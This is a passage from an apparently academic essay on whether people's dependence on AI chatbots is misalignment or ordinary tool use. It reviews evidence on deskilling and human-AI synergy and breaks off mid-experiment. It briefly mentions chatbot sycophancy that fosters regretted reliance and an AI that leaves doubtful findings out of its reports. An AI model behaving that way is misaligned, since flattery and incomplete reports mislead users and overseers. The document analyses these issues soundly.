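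If misalignment means behaviour the developer did not intend, then the developer's stated intentions matter. *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec.

Such a document can change whether a case of dependence counts as misalignment. Suppose a company writes that its chatbot should not encourage reliance that users would later regret. If the trainee accountant loses her skills by relying on the chatbot and regrets it, the chatbot has departed from the company's stated aims. An identical chatbot from a company that promised only fast and accurate answers would cause her the same harm while doing what its developer intended.

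The commitment in Anthropic's constitution is limited. The company admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution and promises to be open about where it falls short, for instance in its published reports on its models. A promise to disclose failures is weaker than a guarantee that users will keep their skills. To disclose that Claude had weakened its users' abilities, Anthropic would first have to measure what they can do without it. The constitution also covers only Claude models for general use, and Anthropic has specialised models that do not fully fit it.

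### When people choose to depend

One objection is that adults may knowingly choose to depend on an AI. The senior partner has balanced thousands of sheets, finds the work dull, and is glad never to do it again. It would be odd to call her chatbot misaligned for giving her what she wants and would still want after thinking it over. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself and that adults sometimes choose to do it. It also suggests that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

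The usual reply is that few people choose dependence in this informed way. The trainee agreed to one corrected sheet after another, but nobody asked her whether she wanted to lose the skill. Her failure to complain doesn't show that she endorses the result. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who had adopted false beliefs with the chatbot's encouragement kept believing them and expressed no regret.

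This reply works for the trainee but not for the partner. Supporters of the misalignment view can accept this and apply their view only to dependence that users would reject on reflection. But that leaves out dependence that users endorse, which can still endanger other people, such as a dispatcher's patients. To call the AI misaligned in that case, supporters would have to say that it should also serve the interests of the patients or the public.

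### When competition leaves no choice

Another objection is that competition can force people to depend on AI no matter how the AI behaves. Of two accounting firms bidding for the same work, one might let its trainees use the chatbot's corrected sheets and deliver in two days, while the other makes them find the errors themselves and takes three. If clients prefer the faster firm, the slower one will have to copy it or lose business. A chatbot that gave only hints would not help much, since a manager in a hurry would replace it with a competitor's product.

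*Who's in Charge?* describes a similar pressure on whole professions. People working with AI may outcompete people working without it, even if what they produce fits human values less well. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it keeps users coming back, and that market forces alone are unlikely to fix it. They suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

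One answer is that the AI's behaviour still affects how much skill people lose under the same pressure. A chatbot could return the corrected sheet with a note on where the error was and how to spot the next one. The note would barely slow the firm down and might preserve some of the trainee's skill. If it did, the original chatbot's behaviour was partly to blame for the loss.

One could also call the market itself misaligned, because it rewards firms for something that neither the trainees nor, in the long run, their clients want. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* uses the word this way when it discusses gradual AI risks, which it attributes to a mismatch between human preferences and the objectives of social systems that depend on AI. If this is misalignment, the main remedies are professional rules and regulation, because a developer cannot retrain a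 market. Someone who considered dependence a separate risk would propose the same remedies.

### How wide a definition?

The most serious objection is that this use of "misalignment" is too broad. If the word covers every harm that involves an AI, then harmful dependence is misalignment by definition, and we learn nothing about the world by calling it that. The table applies four definitions, from narrow to wide, to the trainee and the partner.

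| An AI is misaligned if it ... | Trainee who hopes to qualify | Partner who is glad to give up the work |
|---|---|---|
| knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as Shah and colleagues define it | No, if the developer wanted complete answers | No |
| acts in conflict with human intentions, values or norms, as Bengio and colleagues define it | Probably, since she intends to learn | Probably not |
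| does something the user would not endorse on reflection | Yes | No |
| contributes to any harm | Yes | Yes, if a client loses money during an outage |

The last definition makes the claim empty, because no case of harmful dependence could fall outside it. The definition based on reflection avoids this, since the partner's dependence does not count. *Who's in Charge?* uses a different criterion, treating a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By that standard, someone who has gained satellite navigation is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Many professional skills would not meet this criterion either, so a study that found little disempowerment could still have missed a lot of deskilling.

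Even with a good definition, calling harmful dependence misalignment explains something only if the AI's behaviour affects how much skill people lose. Suppose researchers gave two groups of trainees the same deadlines and equally accurate chatbots, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings and the other on how well users perform months later. If the second group kept more of its skill, the first chatbot's training would be part of the cause of the first group's loss. If both groups lost the same amount, it would be more natural to blame the ease of getting accurate answers, and calling the result misalignment would add little.

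### Treating person and AI as one system

In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that people increasingly think with AI, so researchers should ask whether the person and the AI are aligned as one coupled system, instead of choosing between a fault in the AI and a weakness in the person. In their account, the person sets goals, interprets the context and makes value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and combines information. They argue that each should limit what the other can do, which they call "cognitive co-regulation".

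The main reason Gutoreva and colleagues give is that AI affects people's thinking before they begin to deliberate. For example, a chatbot that summarises a company's accounts selects which figures the accountant sees, so she can reject its conclusion and still be working from its selection. Older approaches to automation assume that a human supervisor can step back and regain control. Gutoreva and colleagues believe this assumption fails once the machine has changed the habits of thought that the supervisor would use to check it.

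They don't consider deskilling bad in itself, since people have always changed how they think as they adopted new tools, such as writing. They see the danger in "unstructured delegation", in which people let AI evaluate information for them without adopting any new practice that keeps their own judgement in use. They want AI systems to give reasons, show where information came from, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

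This approach usefully covers cases in which neither side is clearly at fault, since an accurate chatbot and a sensible trainee with a deadline can produce a bad result together. But Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that its central ideas are hard to measure. They suggest tracking how closely a person's decisions match the AI's over time. This measure alone would not distinguish a dependent accountant from a skilled one, because a skilled accountant will also agree with an accurate chatbot most of the time. Researchers would have to see what each does when the chatbot is wrong or switched off.

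An employer who treats an accountant and a chatbot as one system still needs some idea of how much the software, the training and the deadlines each contributed to a problem before deciding which to change.

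## The case that dependence is ordinary tool use

People who see dependence on AI as ordinary tool use think most cases resemble that of a senior partner who is glad never to balance the books again because a machine now does it. They consider it normal, and often right, to give up a skill to a better tool. They judge the result by how well the person and the tool do the job together, so a fall in unassisted performance matters to them only if somebody will later need that performance.

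### Relying on people who know more

People relied on one another's thinking long before they relied on machines. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat had a particular medical cause. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he would not live long enough to collect it for all of them.

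Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that her irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient cannot read the heart trace and might not understand an explanation of it, but she has good reasons to think the cardiologist has looked into the matter properly. Hardwig argues that these reasons are enough to make her belief rational. If she read a few articles and diagnosed herself, she would replace an informed opinion with a cruder one. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

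Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team examined more than two million photographs to find 47 examples of a rare particle event, and the group that analysed about a third of the data spent roughly 60 person-years on it. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number.

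Hardwig's reasoning also seems to favour deferring to an AI if it has a better record than the cardiologist. But his argument requires a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient may trust a hospital, which trusts a regulator, which trusts a company's test results, and the chain is worthless if nobody tested the AI properly. Hardwig also accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is lying or has a stake in the answer. He thinks bias matters less among fellow experts, because they can test one another's arguments and will detect it. An AI that leaves doubtful spots out of its reports resembles a dishonest expert, and if every radiologist has become a layperson, no fellow expert remains to expose it.

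### Tools as part of the mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, go further and argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he carries everywhere. To visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and makes the same trip. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

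This challenges the practice of judging people by what they can do with the AI switched off. Otto is less competent without his notebook, but Inga would be less competent without part of her brain, and nobody would call that a test of her real ability. Clark and Chalmers also don't think it matters that Otto can't use the notebook in the shower, since Inga loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk. They concede that it might matter if the notebook were often missing when he needed it.

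In their account, the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because he consults it constantly, can get at the information easily and automatically accepts what he reads. A chatbot can meet the first two conditions, but Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that users should not automatically accept its answers, because language models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right. They conclude that someone who uses a chatbot well is consulting it, and has not made it part of her mind.

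Clark's own recent advice fits this. In *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, a *New Scientist* article, Frankel (2025) reports Clark's suggestion that people treat generative AI like a colleague who has some great ideas and is sometimes completely wrong. Clark regards offloading as neither good nor bad in itself. He thinks people can safely be a little lazy when they ask an AI to gather public information, as long as they double-check the results, but he worries that a power cut or cyberattack could take away services that people think with. He has also considered whether an AI can have an extended mind of its own. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot that looks up passages from 58 of Clark's publications. They decided that it did not have an extended mind, which suggests that access to an outside store of information is not always enough for one.

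An outside memory is also easier to tamper with. Frankel describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. The researchers secretly added a word to the typed list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

### What earlier tools did to people's skills

If dependence on AI is ordinary tool use, the record of earlier tools should be reassuring. The best support comes from calculators. In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, Hembree (1984) combined 529 measured effects from 79 research reports on calculators in schools. Average students who used calculators alongside traditional maths lessons got better at pencil-and-paper work. The exception was Grade 4 (about age nine), where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills.

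Ellington's (2000) *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* updated this work with 53 later studies and 307 effects. On tests taken without calculators, students in every grade who had used them in class were better at solving problems than those who had not. Paper-and-pencil calculation improved among low-ability students and average high-school students, and did not change among the rest.

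These results are valuable because they include tests with the tool removed. However, the students were still learning arithmetic in the traditional way, so the studies show that a tool need not prevent learning but provide little evidence about people who hand the work over entirely. Ellington also had too little data to tell whether students retained their skills or could apply them elsewhere. Margondai and colleagues cite this research as evidence that calculators improved skills, but don't mention Grade 4.

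English schools adopted calculators without giving up mental arithmetic, and the advice they receive is similarly conditional. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching*, calculators can improve fluency and understanding if teachers use them thoughtfully, particularly with younger pupils. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* advises that primary pupils use them regularly but not every day. It adds that pupils still need good mental arithmetic, because those without it may have difficulty with harder maths later.

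Evidence on satellite navigation counts against the tool-use view. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, who found that habitual users had worse spatial memory of the kind that depends on the hippocampus, a brain region important for finding one's way, and that their spatial memory declined more steeply over three years. The study did not assign people to use satellite navigation, so something else about heavy users may explain part of the difference. Drivers with weaker spatial memory can also still reach their destinations as long as the device works.

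The "Google effect" is poor evidence for either side. Sparrow and colleagues reported in 2011 that people remember information less well if they expect to be able to look it up later. But Margondai and colleagues point out that other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of this work, including in the Social Sciences Replication Project of 2018.

Offloading may still weaken memory despite those failures. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) cites considerable evidence from other experiments that people remember less of what they can store on a computer, at least partly because they put less effort into learning it. The psychologist Lauren Richmond tells Frankel that someone who writes a shopping list and leaves it at home is worse off than if they had planned to remember the items.

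The largest body of evidence favours the tool-use view, but only loosely. Margondai and colleagues report that in 2025 Benge and Scullin combined 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology. But people whose minds are already failing may stop using computers, which would produce the same pattern. Technology use also includes many activities that make people think harder, such as learning a new program.

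The tool-use view draws support from Cash and colleagues' distinction between skills, such as arithmetic, and basic cognitive abilities, such as attention and working memory. They expect people who offload a skill entirely to lose it or never acquire it, because skills need practice. Basic abilities seem much harder to change. Brain-training exercises, for instance, improve performance on the trained task but barely affect anything else. If practice does so little to raise these abilities, a lack of practice may do little to lower them. In that case, someone who gave up a skill to an AI would keep the general capacity to learn another.

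This evidence about AI is indirect, and schooling is an exception to it. Schooling appears to raise basic abilities modestly, so years of offloading mental work might lower them, especially in early childhood. Cash and colleagues consider the question open.

### When the machine is better than the expert

Where an AI alone outperforms experts, insisting on human skill can lead to more deaths. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 preprint on a Microsoft diagnostic system. The system was right on at least 80% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. That gap probably exaggerates the AI's advantage in ordinary practice, because the cases were unusually hard and the physicians were generalists who had no access to search engines or colleagues.

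Even a much smaller gap would matter. Suppose an AI diagnoses 80% of emergency patients correctly and physicians diagnose 50% correctly. A hospital that relied on the AI would get 30 more diagnoses right in every 100 than a hospital that relied on its physicians alone. Even a total loss of skill might then be worth accepting. If the physicians at the hospital with the AI could diagnose nobody while it was down, their hospital would still get more diagnoses right than the other, as long as the AI was down less than 37.5% of the time.

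Having physicians practise diagnosing without the AI can also harm patients. Suppose they diagnose one patient in 100 without it for practice, and the AI is down for one patient in 1,000. Among 100,000 patients, the practice would cause about 300 extra wrong diagnoses and prevent at most 50 during outages. That is a good reason to practise on old cases, or to let the AI check each diagnosis before anyone acts on it, rather than to stop practising.

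These calculations depend on how much better the AI is than physicians. Its lead may be smaller in a hospital than on test cases, because patients may be confused or unwilling to mention a symptom, and a generalist can call a specialist. The AI can also be better on average and still miss cases that physicians catch. Those cases would go undiagnosed if physicians lost their skill, although a person working with a stronger AI often does worse than the AI alone.

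Surgeons have already been through a similar change. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, a *Newsweek* article (Tanner, 2026), describes the experience of Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and an executive at the MetroHealth System. He used to worry that younger doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they don't need to, because better technology lets surgeons handle many of these complications without open surgery.

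Chehade's story is one surgeon's recollection, and it gives no figures on what happened to patients in the meantime. It covers "many" complications, not all, so some patients may still need a surgeon who can operate the old way. Chehade thinks such solutions come only if people work towards them.

### When losing a skill is harmless

Taken together, the philosophy and the history suggest four conditions under which someone can lose a skill without harm.

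- **The tool stays available.** Otto can rely on his notebook because he nearly always has it with him, while Richmond's shopper has left her list at home.
- **People can check its results without the skill.** Hardwig's patient cannot read a heart trace, but she can ask other doctors about her cardiologist.
- **Enough other people keep the skill.** A physicist can trust a colleague's measurement partly because other physicists could expose a bad one.
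- **People can relearn it in time.** A surgeon who has never opened an abdomen cannot learn how during an emergency.

The loss of a skill can be harmless without meeting all four conditions. If enough colleagues keep the skill and can step in quickly, it hardly matters how long one person would need to relearn it. The ability to check the tool's output is harder to do without, because a tool that never breaks down can still give wrong answers.

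| | Arithmetic | Navigation | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool stay available? | Yes. Calculators are cheap and need no network. | Usually, but batteries die and signals fail. | Less reliably. A hospital's AI may depend on a network and a single supplier. |
| Can people check it without the skill? | Mostly. A second calculator will catch a typing error. | Yes in a city, where a wrong turn is soon obvious. In the mountains it may be too late. | Sometimes. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but a missed one may stay hidden for months. |
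| Do enough others keep the skill? | Yes, because schools still teach it. | Yes, among people such as mountain guides. | For now. It depends on how hospitals train new doctors. |
| Can people relearn it in time? | Yes, for most everyday sums. | Before a trip, but not when already lost. | No. Training takes years. |

An adult who has forgotten long division is in little danger, but the same is not true of a nine-year-old who has yet to learn it and will need it for algebra. Losing the ability to navigate is harmless for most city drivers but dangerous for a mountain rescuer.

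For diagnosis, the answer varies within the profession. A doctor who can no longer identify a rare inherited disease can usually wait a day for the AI to come back, but one who can no longer tell that a patient is going into shock may have only minutes. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a *Newsweek* conference that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is not there, and asked which skills clinicians need to retain. The four conditions give a partial answer: clinicians need to retain the skills a patient may need before anyone can restore the AI or find a colleague.

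### Judgement in many fields at once

The main objection to the tool-use view is that AI takes over thinking that earlier tools left to people. Margondai and colleagues explain that earlier tools stored information or did calculations while people composed their own thoughts, whereas generative AI also does the composing. *Human-Centered AI Metacognition* (2026) similarly contrasts older digital tools, which mostly retrieved and processed information, with AI systems that reason and support decisions.

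An AI's advice is harder to check than a calculator's answer. A shopkeeper with a calculator still decides which numbers to add, and would notice if a loaf of bread came to £4,000. If she asks an AI whether to close her second shop, it may choose the relevant figures, weigh them and recommend an answer. To check that advice, she needs much the same judgement she has stopped using.

The objection is also that AI affects many fields at once, whereas calculators replaced little of the work of doctors, lawyers and editors. If all of them now hand their judgement to AI, the people who would normally catch a mistake may be relying on the same system that made it. Clark also warns Frankel that if people stop producing original work, language models will increasingly train on their own output and get worse.

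Defenders of the tool-use view can reply that handing over judgement is nothing new. Hardwig's patient relies on a cardiologist's judgement, and Hardwig thought everyone relies on others in this way in almost every field outside their own. Some judgements can also be checked. Finding a mathematical proof can take great insight, but a computer can verify each step once someone has written the proof in a suitable formal language. People can also choose how much to hand over. Cash and colleagues expect that having an AI submit the answer to a maths problem would affect a student differently from asking it how to approach the problem. Margondai and colleagues themselves describe the idea that generative AI will break the historical pattern as a hypothesis with early and limited support.

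The reply is convincing against the claim that relying on outside judgement is unprecedented, but less so about the number of fields affected, because Hardwig assumed that somebody in each field keeps the expertise. His patient can safely defer to a cardiologist because cardiologists do not all defer to the same source. Once they all defer to the same AI, somebody must either test it thoroughly enough to replace the scrutiny of fellow experts or keep enough cardiologists practised at diagnosing without it. Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. Hospitals would have to make the same choice about diagnosis, and pay for years of training in a skill that the AI seems to make unnecessary on most days.

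## How well people and AI perform together

If AI is an ordinary tool, people should do a job better with it than without it. Researchers have tested this in hundreds of experiments. Some have also tested whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. The second comparison matters for human oversight, which assumes that a person will improve on what the AI would do by itself.

### Synergy and augmentation

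Human augmentation is the amount by which a person with an AI outperforms the same person alone. Human-AI synergy is the amount by which the two together outperform the better of the two alone:

- augmentation = team score − human score
- synergy = team score − the higher of the human score and the AI score

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each read the same 100 scans and decide whether each one shows a tumour.

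| | Number of scans |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 66 |
| Only the AI is right | 19 |
| Only the radiologist is right | 9 |
| Both are wrong | 6 |

Alone, the radiologist gets 75 of 100 scans right and the AI gets 85. When they work together, she reads each scan, looks at the AI's answer and makes the final decision. If they agree, she keeps the shared answer, which is right on 66 scans and wrong on 6. The team's score therefore depends on the 28 scans where they disagree. If she chose the right answer on all 28, the team would get 94 scans right.

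On a good day, she accepts the AI's answer in 80% of the 19 cases where only the AI is right, which adds 15.2 correct answers. She keeps her own answer in 60% of the 9 cases where only she is right, which adds 5.4. With the 66 cases that both get right, the team scores 86.6. That is 11.6 more than she scores alone (augmentation) and 1.6 more than the AI scores alone (synergy).

On a bad day, she accepts the AI's correct answers just as often but keeps her own answer in only 30% of the 9 cases where she is right and the AI is wrong. The team scores 66 + 15.2 + 2.7 = 83.9. Augmentation is still 8.9, but synergy is −1.1, so the hospital would have got more scans right by using the AI alone. A study that compared the team's score only with hers alone would report a large benefit on both days.

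Synergy can also fall because the AI improves. Suppose a new version gets 95 of the 100 scans right. The AI and the radiologist are both right on 72 scans, only the AI is right on 23, only the radiologist is right on 3, and both are wrong on 2. If she chooses as well as she did on her good day, the team scores 92.2. Augmentation rises to 17.2, but synergy drops to −2.8. Her skill and care haven't changed, so negative synergy alone doesn't show that a person has become dependent.

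### How often to follow the AI, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual test of reliance, whether people accept good advice and reject bad, leads to contradictions. On her bad day, the radiologist accepts 6.3 wrong answers from the AI and rejects 3.8 right ones, so by this test her main fault seems to be relying on it too much. Yet following it every time would have raised the score from 83.9 to 85.

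Guo and colleagues therefore separate how often a person follows the AI from whether she follows it in the right cases. They define her reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI when the two of them disagree. That is 67% on the good day (18.8 of 28 scans) and 77% on the bad day (21.5 of 28). They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the scans contain enough information to settle every disagreement. The comparison then works as follows:

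1. The baseline is the score of the better partner alone, which is 85.
2. The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score, which is 94. She follows the AI in 19 of the 28 disagreements, or 68%. The gap of 9 points is the most that working together could add.
3. Next, suppose the rational decision-maker has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real radiologist does, but can still choose the best cases in which to do so. She would score 93.8 at the good day's reliance level and 91.5 at the bad day's.
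4. The drop from 94 to this score is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining drop to the real score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

| | Good day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | 86.6 | 83.9 |
| Augmentation | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| Synergy | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| Reliance loss | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Discrimination loss | 7.2 | 7.6 |

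On the good day, the radiologist follows the AI almost exactly as often as she should, but still falls 7.4 points short of the benchmark. She needs a way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, since telling her to trust the AI more often or less often would barely help.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they re-analysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and together they did better than either alone. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had made people rely on it too much. Participants did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, and they achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

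In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even a perfectly rational decision-maker would barely have beaten the AI, so the participants' failure to beat it is weak evidence about how well they used it.

The benchmark is hard to calculate when every question is different. Guo and colleagues mainly used a method that assumes the rational decision-maker could learn the answer to each question, which overstates what anyone could achieve. Their conclusions held when they checked them with a more cautious estimate.

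### What 370 results show

The best-known evidence on synergy is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases and included a paper only if it reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Their experiments produced 370 results because many tested several conditions or measured performance in several ways.

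Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely scores vary within the groups. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the overestimation of effects in small studies. For example, suppose 20 radiologists working alone average 75 and another 20 working with an AI average 81, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The difference is 0.6 standard deviations, J is about 0.98, and g is about 0.59. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

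| | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all results | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy when people chose between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy when people created something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy when the human was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

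People did considerably better with an AI than without one, but on average the pair did slightly worse than the better of the two would have done alone. On a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the pair would score about 6 points higher than the person alone and about 2 points lower than the better of the two alone.

The results differed by type of task. About 85% came from decisions between fixed options, such as whether a review is fake, and these showed a loss on average. Only 34 came from creative tasks with open-ended answers, such as writing or making an image. Their average was positive and significantly higher than the average for decisions, but not clearly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in.

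Which partner was stronger made an even bigger difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, which was better than either alone.

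Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Their analysis does not test this explanation, but the explanation fits the loop that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, in which people who lose skill also become worse at judging the AI.

On average, people and AI performed no better together when the AI explained its answers or stated how confident it was, two popular ideas for improving teamwork. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to say whether that works better.

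The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that researchers had been more likely to publish studies in which the AI helped people, so the augmentation figure may be too high. They found no such sign for synergy.

An average score also counts all mistakes equally, so in the example of 100 scans, a missed cancer and a needless follow-up each lower the score by one point. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the paper, a referee who had read an early draft argued that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions mainly to guard against rare errors, which average performance does not capture. In the final paper, Vaccaro and colleagues agree that it may be worth including people who prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. The negative synergy figure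 is therefore not a good argument for removing human oversight from such decisions, but it isn't evidence that the oversight works either.

### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In October 2026, the same researchers published an analysis of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, with very little human involvement. The analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

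Augmentation was 0.53, close to the earlier figure. Only 171 of the results (9%) included a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done. Among those 171, synergy was −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

This does not mean that teams have become worse at working together. The interval overlaps with the one from 2024, and the estimate shrinks to −0.20 without the most unusual experiments. Synergy can also fall even when people choose as well as before, as the example of the improved AI shows.

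Human-AI teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

The automated method could have introduced errors. An AI from a different company re-checked samples of 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. It agreed with 83% of the decisions about which full papers to include, and the disagreements were over papers whose full text it could not get. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that different AI systems may make similar mistakes and that their own human checks were small.

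### Did people have a chance to learn?

A radiologist who never finds out which of the AI's answers were wrong has little chance of learning when to overrule it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this partly explains the disappointing results on synergy. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis had been able to learn. In the typical study, people came for one session, had no practice and completed about 30 trials without finding out whether they were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer.

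| | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results with feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All results without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

(A credible interval is the range that probably contains the true value, given the data and the assumptions of the analysis.)

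The difference was largest in studies where the AI explained its answers. In those studies, the team tended to do better than the better partner alone when people received feedback, and clearly worse when they did not. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. An explanation may sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and someone who never learns the right answer cannot tell.

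This is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the estimate is based on 24 results from four papers. One of the four was the law-school experiment, whose designers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. That gave the human-AI team a better chance of outperforming either partner alone, with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues found that the direction of the effect held when they accounted for other features of the studies one at a time. But they acknowledge that the comparison is correlational, because none of the 74 papers compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback.

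Averages over a whole session might also hide improvement, because they mix people's first attempts with their last. Berger and colleagues had data on each trial for three of the studies. Participants learned to follow a better-performing AI, but only when they had useful information.

Feedback is also harder to provide at work. A participant in an experiment can see the correct answer within seconds, but a radiologist may wait months to find out that she missed a tumour, or never find out. In these experiments, "learning" mostly means learning when to trust the AI, and someone could become very good at that without getting better at the task itself.

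### Could people have known better?

Another criticism, made in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), is that an experiment can show people's decisions to be flawed only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision. Participants who follow bad advice have not necessarily decided badly, because the best decision given what they knew can still turn out badly. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has decided sensibly, even if it stays dry.

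In one example, participants in an experiment decide whether to book flights. They see an AI's prediction of whether a flight will be delayed, along with a confidence figure, and they know that the AI is right 80% of the time. But nobody tells them how often flights in the experiment are delayed or exactly what the confidence figure means. If they follow a wrong prediction, the researchers might call it overreliance, even though a perfectly rational participant could not have calculated the chance of a delay from the information provided.

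Studies that find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions often don't give participants enough information to identify the best decision. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers also judged participants by a different scoring rule from the one used to reward them.

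The criticism does not invalidate the main results on synergy. Hullman and colleagues accept that a proper randomised experiment can still show that one group scored higher than another. If teams scored lower than the AI alone, that remains true whatever the participants knew, but it doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

The same caution applies to overreliance as a whole. If an AI is right 85% of the time and a radiologist cannot spot its mistakes, it may be sensible for her to follow it every time. She will then follow wrong advice in 15 cases out of 100. To reduce that number, the hospital would have to give her better information or training, because more effort alone would not help.

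### Following a chatbot that is wrong

More recent experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants questions they could have answered correctly themselves. The experiments studied "cognitive surrender", the researchers' term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use the AI as an aid but keep thinking.

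In three experiments by Shaw and Nave, 1,372 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each question. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random.

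The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory, about a third of whom had no chatbot. The others consulted theirs on just over half of the questions. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

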